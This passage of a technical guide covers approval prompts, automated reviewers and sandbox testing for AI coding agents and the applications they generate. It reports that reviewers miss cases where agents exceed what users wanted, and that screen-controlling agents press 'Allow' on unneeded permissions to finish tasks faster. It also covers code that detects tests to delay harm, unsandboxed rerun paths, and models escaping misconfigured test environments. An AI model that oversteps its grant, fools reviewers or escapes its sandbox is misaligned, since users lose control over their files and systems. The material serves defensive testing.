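| At the first use of each kind of access | 3 | The need for the access is easier to see | The application waits in the middle of its run, and later uses pass without a question |
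| Once per task | 1 | The user sees all the access together | The user has to decide before seeing any results |
| Only when the application reaches a limit | 0 | A question signals something unusual | Somebody has to set the limits beforehand |

Asking before each action suits an agent that proposes a few consequential steps, such as sending an email, but not a running program, which may open thousands of files. Asking only at a preset limit works well for known tasks, but nobody has set limits for an application the agent has just written.

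A host for generated applications can therefore combine the last two methods by requesting approval for the grant once, and afterwards only for access that the grant doesn't cover.

In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points within a task to confirming once at the end. These preferences show which interruptions people will accept, but not when they decide best.

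Some systems adapt the timing of their checks to the user. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that checks in less often with a user who approves nearly everything. In its evaluation, the agent stopped asking a simulated user with a 95% approval rate to approve low-risk plans, but still checked in when there were signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files.

An approval rate doesn't show why a user approves. A tired user who approves 93% of prompts, the Claude Code average, would look much like the simulated user who trusts the agent. The system might then respond to inattention by asking for approval even less often. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The host could instead ask the user whether to stop showing a particular kind of prompt.

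### What automated reviewers see and miss

An automated reviewer is a model or rule system that allows or refuses an agent's actions in place of a person. It doesn't get tired, and many people already rely on one. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in Claude Code now start with automated review on every subscription plan. Sessions that a program starts from the command line still start in manual mode. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the reviewer may be the only protection the user's files have against a harmful shell command.

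*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this reviewer works. Reading and editing files inside the project needs no review. Shell commands go to a two-stage classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls. If the classifier refuses a command, the agent is told and can try something else.

Leaving out the results makes it harder for text planted in a file to influence the reviewer, but it also hides information the reviewer may need. When the agent starts the expense application with `python expenses.py`, the reviewer may have seen the code the agent wrote, because that was part of an earlier tool call, but it hasn't seen the code in the PDF library or the scripts the library starts.

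An automated reviewer can make a false approval, which lets a harmful action through, or a false refusal, which blocks a legitimate one. Wu, Chen and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own figure, its reviewer misses 17% of real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

Wu, Chen and colleagues ran their own test with two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 ordinary development requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out naively, for example by revealing a password. The second, YoloFS-Ext, contains 102 requests to run a tool whose code also destroys a file. Each of these has a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool, so blocking the harmless version is always a false refusal.

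| Approval system | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's automated reviewer | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER, in the researchers' own agent | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers built CAPER themselves, so the comparison isn't neutral. They ran Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer of its commands. The result therefore describes the design of Claude Code's reviewer, and Anthropic's own models might do better or worse. Each system attempted each task only once. The share of tasks that end in harm isn't exactly the rate of false approvals, because an agent sometimes avoids the harmful command by itself.

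The 17% comes from real use and the 62.7% from tasks that hide the harm where the reviewer can't see it, so the two figures don't contradict each other. A builder can learn more by comparing the second and third rows, because they used the same agent and reviewing model and differed only in the approval method.

Ambiguous instructions cause another kind of error. Yan cites a separate test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately vague requests. OpenAI's Codex also has an automated reviewer, but in the default sandbox it reviews only requests to leave the workspace. Wu, Chen and colleagues left it out because it would never have reviewed most of the harmful actions in their tasks.

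### Deciding from a trial run

CAPER stands for "consequence-aware permission". Before it decides about a shell command, it runs the command and records what happens:

1. The system takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and records its system calls. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. Software condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and access to credentials. For output and attempted connections, the report also lists files that the same process had read beforehand.
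4. A model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. Otherwise the system restores the snapshot and tells the agent what was wrong.

The report has to be short because a complete record would be too long for the model to handle well. On SABER, the median record of system calls was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB.

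To find out what the trial run contributes, the researchers gave the same reviewing model different information about the YoloFS-Ext tasks.

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model saw only the text, it blocked most of the harmless commands. Predicted effects made it safer but no more selective. It could tell a dangerous tool from a harmless one only when it saw the observed effects. Similarly, predicted effects on a host's approval screen could probably warn people about a command but not show that it is safe.

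The review also has to come from outside the agent. In YoloFS, an earlier system, the agent sees a summary of its changes after each command and can undo them. It undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

The trial run added about half a second to each command that CAPER allowed and 1.5 seconds to each one it blocked. The reviewing model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about as long as it took without the report.

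The missing network is a bigger obstacle for the expense application, because its request for exchange rates fails during the trial run and it may stop before it writes the spreadsheet. If the host has already downloaded the rates, the application can finish offline, and the report will cover the whole run. Otherwise the trial run needs a proxy that records each request and returns placeholder data, as Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest.

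Like any test run, the trial can miss what the program does with other receipts. Code that detects a test can also delay harmful actions until the test is over. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to CAPER. The system also leaves other tools, such as those for editing files, to the agent's host.

### Agents that answer permission dialogs

Some agents operate a phone or computer through its screen, so they can press buttons meant for the user. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines what they do when an Android-style permission dialog appears during a task. In one example, an agent has to set an alarm, and the clock app asks for microphone access so that the user can stop alarms by voice. The alarm works without this access, so the agent should refuse or ask the user, but pressing "Allow" is the quickest way to continue the task.

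The main experiment used 67 tasks in five apps. The researchers inserted a dialog at the third step of each task, in four versions that ranged from requesting a necessary permission to requesting a risky and unnecessary one. Testing four models on every version of each task made 1,072 trials. Each model received a screenshot and the screen's text, so unreadable text can't explain the wrong decisions.

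A smaller experiment changed only the name of the app that made the request:

| Agent's task | Request from Calendar | Request from PiMusic, a music app |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar task | Granted in 26 of 32 trials | Granted in 0 of 32 |
| PiMusic task | Granted in 9 of 32 trials | Granted in 12 of 32 |

The permission, the stated reason and the buttons were identical throughout. During a calendar task, naming the app "Calendar" raised the number of approvals from 0 to 26. It makes sense to consider who is asking, but these decisions depended heavily on the app's name, which its developer chooses.

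The models also differed widely, which the totals don't show. When the agent was working in PiMusic, Gemini granted the request from Calendar in all eight trials, while GPT-5 and Qwen granted it in none. Better instructions reduced unnecessary approvals for some models but sometimes also led them to refuse permissions that the task needed. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, so the exact rates may be out of date.

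The paper suggests separating task execution from permission approval. For a host, this means an agent that controls the screen must not be able to press "Run once" in the expense application's approval dialog. Otherwise the host would record the user's consent to a request the user never saw. The host can show the dialog in a window the agent can't operate, or on another device such as the user's phone.

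### Frequent prompts or opaque review

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 research proposals for permission systems that individual users can adjust. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

| Agent | How it handled permissions | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Settings for each permission: always allow, needs approval or blocked | Ensure that "needs approval" always led to a question |
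| Claude Cowork | Frequent prompts, with permissions that last for a session | Withdraw a folder permission in the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that a permission covers | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | Approve or refuse individual actions |
| Codex | Prompts, with optional automated review | Use automated review for some tools and not others |

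Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often make users choose between answering frequent prompts and leaving decisions to a model whose reasoning they can't see and may not be able to influence. The Claude chatbot mixed the two approaches without telling the user. It created an email draft without asking even though "needs approval" was selected, and according to the browser's technical log, the system had marked the action as not requiring approval. Cowork's problem was that an old session still had its permissions when the user reopened it, although a new session started without them.

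The products' code isn't public, so these findings come from using the products, which change quickly. Still, the missing controls matter in practice because users need a way to revoke access to a folder they approved by mistake, and they expect to be asked when they choose "needs approval".

Of the 21 research proposals, twelve reduce the user's work, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting what the user would want. Eleven define their policies in a formal notation. Twelve enforce policies without relying on a model's judgement, either with fixed rules or by asking the user. None fully achieves all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

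The choice is hardest for a general agent, because nobody knows in advance which actions it will attempt. A host that enforces one approved grant for a generated application can largely avoid that choice. If the host adds an automated reviewer, perhaps to check for requests that don't fit the task, it should show the user which decisions the reviewer made and let the user turn the reviewer off.

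## Testing whether screen, declaration and boundary agree

Careful users and automated reviewers both rely on the host's description of its limits. If the expense application's approval screen lists one server but the proxy isn't running, neither can tell. The host builder can check for this before real users approve anything by running the application and a few small test programs on a machine with made-up receipts.

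### Turning the approval screen into tests

The tester first lists each promise on the approval screen with the result that would confirm it. Each promise needs to be tested with an action that must succeed and one that must fail, because a host that blocked everything would pass every test of a forbidden action. For example, OpenAI says that Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the workspace or runs commands that need the network. The four tests are an edit inside the workspace, an edit outside it, a command that works offline and a command that connects to a server.

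| Promise on the expense application's screen | Must succeed | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the Receipts folder | Open a made-up receipt | Change a receipt; open a file in Documents |
| Connects only to the rate server, on port 443 | Request a rate | Use another server name or port; connect without the proxy |
| Writes to a private temporary folder | Create and rename a file there | Create a file in the home folder |
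| Any program it starts has the same limits | Open a receipt from a child process | Repeat every forbidden action from a child process |
| The result becomes a new file after a preview | Save the spreadsheet | Replace an existing file with the same name |
| The permission ends with the run | Finish within ten minutes | Keep running after ten minutes; start again without a new approval |

For the forbidden reads, the tester creates harmless marker files, each containing a different random string. Apache Magpie's guide warns against testing a boundary by printing a real credentials file, because a broken boundary would reveal the secret. It also requires a test file that definitely exists, because some sandboxes make a blocked file look like a missing one. Other sandboxes replace the blocked file with an empty placeholder. In either case, the tester can tell whether the read was blocked by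 checking whether the program obtained the marker file's string.

The test programs have to run exactly as the application will. In Claude Code, commands that a user types at the `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells testers to have Claude run the commands instead. Apache Magpie's quick network test tries to download a page with `curl` and passes if a permission rule blocks the command. A pass shows that the rule blocks `curl`, but the expense application connects from its own code, which the rule doesn't apply to. The tester should therefore write the tests as small programs and start them through the host's normal launcher, with the expense application's grant.

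The network tests need a server that the tester owns and that has two names, only one of which is on the allowlist. The test grant uses the allowed name in place of `rates.example.com`. If the program can reach the server under both names, the host may be filtering by IP address instead of by name.

The test server should be on a different machine from the sandbox. On Linux, each command in Claude Code's sandbox has its own private `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself, so a direct connection to a test server on the same computer would fail even if the allowlist were wrong. The error message can help to distinguish this failure from a refusal by the proxy, because in Claude Code a proxy refusal can appear as a 403 response, which a blocked direct connection doesn't produce.

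A permitted action can also fail even though its rule is correct. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* notes that on Linux its sandbox runtime applies write permissions only to paths that already exist. A permitted write to the scratch folder may therefore fail if the folder doesn't exist at launch.

### Recording effects from outside the application

The application's own log is poor evidence because faulty or malicious code can leave things out. Zhang and colleagues assume in their measurements that the code under test cannot alter the recorded evidence. For the expense application, the records must therefore be stored where the sandbox cannot write.

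The tester needs several records of a run because no single one covers everything. Comparing the disk before and after the run reveals new and changed files but not reads, so the tester also needs a trace of the system calls that open files. The proxy's log lists the connections that went through the proxy. The test server's log also includes connections that bypassed the proxy, and because the server decrypts the traffic, the tester can see what the application sent.

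The tester can search all of these records, along with the finished spreadsheet and the error messages, for the marker strings. A made-up shop name in a receipt also works as a marker. If the name appears in a request for exchange rates, the application is sending out receipt details, which its permissions allow but its task doesn't require. Finding no marker is weaker evidence, because code can encode a string before sending it.

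Before the real run, the tester should check the recording itself by running a program with known effects, including a file read by a child process, and confirming that every effect appears in the records. The comparison should also include failed runs, since an application can change files before it crashes.

### Comparing the four records

Suppose the host runs the expense application on 12 made-up receipts. The grant column must come from the rules in force, because copying it from the declaration would hide any error the host made in translating the declaration into rules.

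| Effect | Screen | Declaration | Grant | Observed | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `Receipts/` | Shown | Listed | Allowed | 12 files opened | Nothing |
| Read `.config/pdf/settings` in the home folder | Not shown | Not listed | Allowed by a broad rule for `.config` | File opened once | The boundary |
| Connect to the rate server | Shown | Listed | Allowed | One connection | Nothing |
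| Connect to `files.pythonhosted.org:443` | Shown | Listed | Allowed | No connection | The declaration |
| Write to `scratch/` | Shown | Listed | Allowed | One file created and renamed | Nothing |
| Read the marker file in Documents | Ruled out | Not listed | Refused | Test program refused | Nothing |

The second row is the undeclared file read. The PDF library opened its settings file, and the boundary allowed this because the host builder had allowed access to the whole `.config` folder along with the system libraries. That folder can also contain login tokens for other programs. The easiest repair would be to add the settings file to the declaration, which would make the row match but leave the rest of the folder accessible.

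The host builder should therefore narrow the boundary's rule first and run the test again. If the application works without the file, nothing else needs to change. If it fails, the agent can put a settings file in the program folder or add that one file to the declaration, which also lists it on the approval screen. If the boundary had refused the read originally, it would have been correct, and only the application or its declaration would have needed work.

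The fourth row is the unused network permission. The agent listed the package server so that the library could download data for reading scanned pages, but the installer now downloads that data beforehand. The tester should first include a scanned receipt in the run, because the library might contact the server only when it reads one. If the permission is still unused, the agent should remove the entry from the declaration, and the host then generates a narrower grant and a shorter screen.

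Two other mismatches would indicate a fault in the host's own code. If the grant allows more than the declaration requests, the translation is faulty or a default rule is too broad. If the screen differs from the grant, the fault is in the code that builds the screen.

### Crash tests

The crash tests use programs designed to fail. These tests should run in a disposable virtual machine because a missing limit could bring down the whole system. During each test, another program sends the host a status request every second to check whether it still responds.

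| Test program | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Requests memory until something stops it | The program ends at its memory limit, and the host reports that cause |
| Waits forever for a reply | The watchdog ends it |
| Reports progress on the same receipt forever | The deadline for the whole run ends it |
| Starts a child process and exits, while the child writes to a file every second | The host ends the child too, and the file stops growing |
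| Fills the scratch folder with one large file | Writes fail at the quota, and the host can still save its own records |
| Fills the scratch folder with millions of empty files | The same |

An older spreadsheet should be in place before each test, and it should be unchanged afterwards.

The tester should also force-quit the host itself and check what it leaves behind. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox temporarily creates empty read-only files to protect settings files that don't exist yet. According to Anthropic, these files remain if something kills the session before it removes them, and later sessions may then be unable to save the user's permission choices. A host with a similar fault might lose a refusal that the user thought it had stored.

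### Changes after the approval

A host can pass every test on the first run and still apply an old approval to something new. After approving the expense application, the tester therefore changes one thing at a time.

| Change | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerated code, same access | Changes one character of the program | The host rejects the old grant and issues a new one for the same access |
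| Regenerated code, more access | Adds a second folder to the declaration | The host asks about that folder before running anything |
| New dependency | Replaces the PDF library with different code under the same name and version number | The host notices the difference and rejects the old grant |
| Restarted session | Closes the host and starts the application again after "Run once" | The host shows a new approval screen |
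| Revoked permission | Withdraws access to Receipts during a run | The host ends the application, and the next run cannot open a receipt |

The correct result after a restart depends on which option the user chose. In Claude Code, answering "Yes" to a request for a server lasts for the session, while "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule for later sessions. The tester should restart after each answer and expect to be asked again only after "Yes". Zed also lets users grant a request for a single tool action or for longer.

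Testing revocation takes two programs, one that reopens a receipt every second and one that opens a receipt once and keeps reading it. A host might stop the first but not the second, because new rules often don't affect files that are already open. For example, when a user edits the file limits during a Claude Code session, the new limits apply from the next command, so a program already running may keep its old access.

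Apache Magpie recommends repeating its checks after every upgrade of the host software, Claude Code, in case the new version silently allows an action that the old one blocked.

### When the boundary cannot start

To test whether the host still runs applications when part of the boundary is missing, the tester disables that part, for example by renaming the `bubblewrap` program or stopping the proxy. The tester then asks the host to run an application whose first action is to create a marker file. If the file appears, the host ran generated code without its full boundary.

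If the sandbox fails, the host should refuse to run the application, because the user agreed only to a program that could read one folder and contact one server. A warning isn't enough, because the user can't judge what unread code will do without those limits. Running the application anyway would also let an attacker escape the limits by making the sandbox fail.

Many products are more permissive, including Claude Code, which also has no sandbox on native Windows. OpenAI describes an intermediate approach for Codex on Linux. If `bubblewrap` is missing, Codex uses a bundled helper program and warns at startup if the helper cannot create the isolation it needs. The documentation doesn't state whether commands still run after this warning, so a tester has to try it. Apache Magpie's container gateway checks whether its filtering proxy responds. If it doesn't, the gateway by default logs a warning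 and creates containers without the proxy settings.

| Product | Default when the boundary or part of it is unavailable | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Runs commands without a sandbox | `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit at startup |
| Codex on Linux | Tries a bundled helper and warns if that fails | Not described |
| Cursor | Asks the user | Not described |
| Zed on Linux | May run the command without a sandbox | Not described |
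| Apache Magpie's container gateway | Creates containers without the filtering proxy | `--egress require` refuses to create them |

A working sandbox can also include a permitted way to run commands outside it. Plaskett found one in every agent he reviewed in May 2026. When Claude Code's agent proposes rerunning a failed command outside the sandbox, the mode determines whether the user decides, a second model decides, or the command runs without a prompt. If the user has added a rule to avoid prompts for a command, that rule also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox. The setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` disables these reruns, and a host that relies on Claude Code's sandbox needs both this setting and `failIfUnavailable`. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a setting with the same name in the company's coding agent, which by default can also ask to run an incompatible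 command outside the sandbox. The tester should trigger such a request with a forbidden probe, then decline it.

When a host refuses to run something, users who can't work within the boundary will look for a way around it. In *Linux sandbox*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Antigravity's agent could no longer run commands after an update, blames its sandbox component, and asks for a supported way to switch it off. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. A coding agent that refuses every command is useless, which helps to explain the permissive defaults. A host that refuses to start one expense application causes much less trouble, and it can show the user which component is missing and how to install it.

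### How much a clean result proves

As Zhang and colleagues point out, one observed effect missing from an approval record disproves the claim that the record covers everything, but a run without such a gap doesn't prove it. Repeated runs can put a number on the remaining uncertainty. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

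*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With no failures in 60 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%, and with none in 300, it is 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers. If 5% or more of runs failed, a tester would see 60 clean trials in a row less than 5% of the time, but the actual failure rate could be well below 5%.

The trials have to vary as real use does. A file rule usually gives the same answer every time, so repeating one forbidden read 300 times proves little more than doing it once. The calculation is more useful for things that change between runs, such as whether the agent's declaration covers what its code does. Measuring that takes 60 separately generated applications rather than 60 runs of one. Retries don't count as extra trials. Zhang and colleagues recorded 149 attempts, of which 139 succeeded, but kept only the latest success for each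 combination of agent and task, which left 111.

The bound applies only to the tested conditions. If no test receipt contained a scanned page, the result doesn't cover scanned pages. A new model or library version requires new trials. Even a 1% bound may be too high for a busy host, because it allows up to ten failures per thousand runs.

### Deliberate attempts to get out

In 2026, capable models got out of test environments that people had misconfigured. The tests described so far wouldn't measure how well a host resists such attempts, because they use ordinary requests, while someone trying to escape looks for an unusual one that the boundary handles wrongly. If an escape requires one particular sequence of 20 steps, it may never occur in 300 ordinary trials. The 1% bound doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the sequence, because the escape could work every time.

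Testing how well the boundary resists escape requires people or models that look for a way out, know how the boundary works and can adjust after each failure. They should work against a copy of the host with no real data or credentials and no connection to other people's systems. Published flaws are a good place to start, since Plaskett found that vulnerabilities in one coding agent often appeared in another with a similar design. If the team finds nothing, the builder should record how long it tried, what access it had and which methods it used, rather than a failure rate, which would have no clear meaning.
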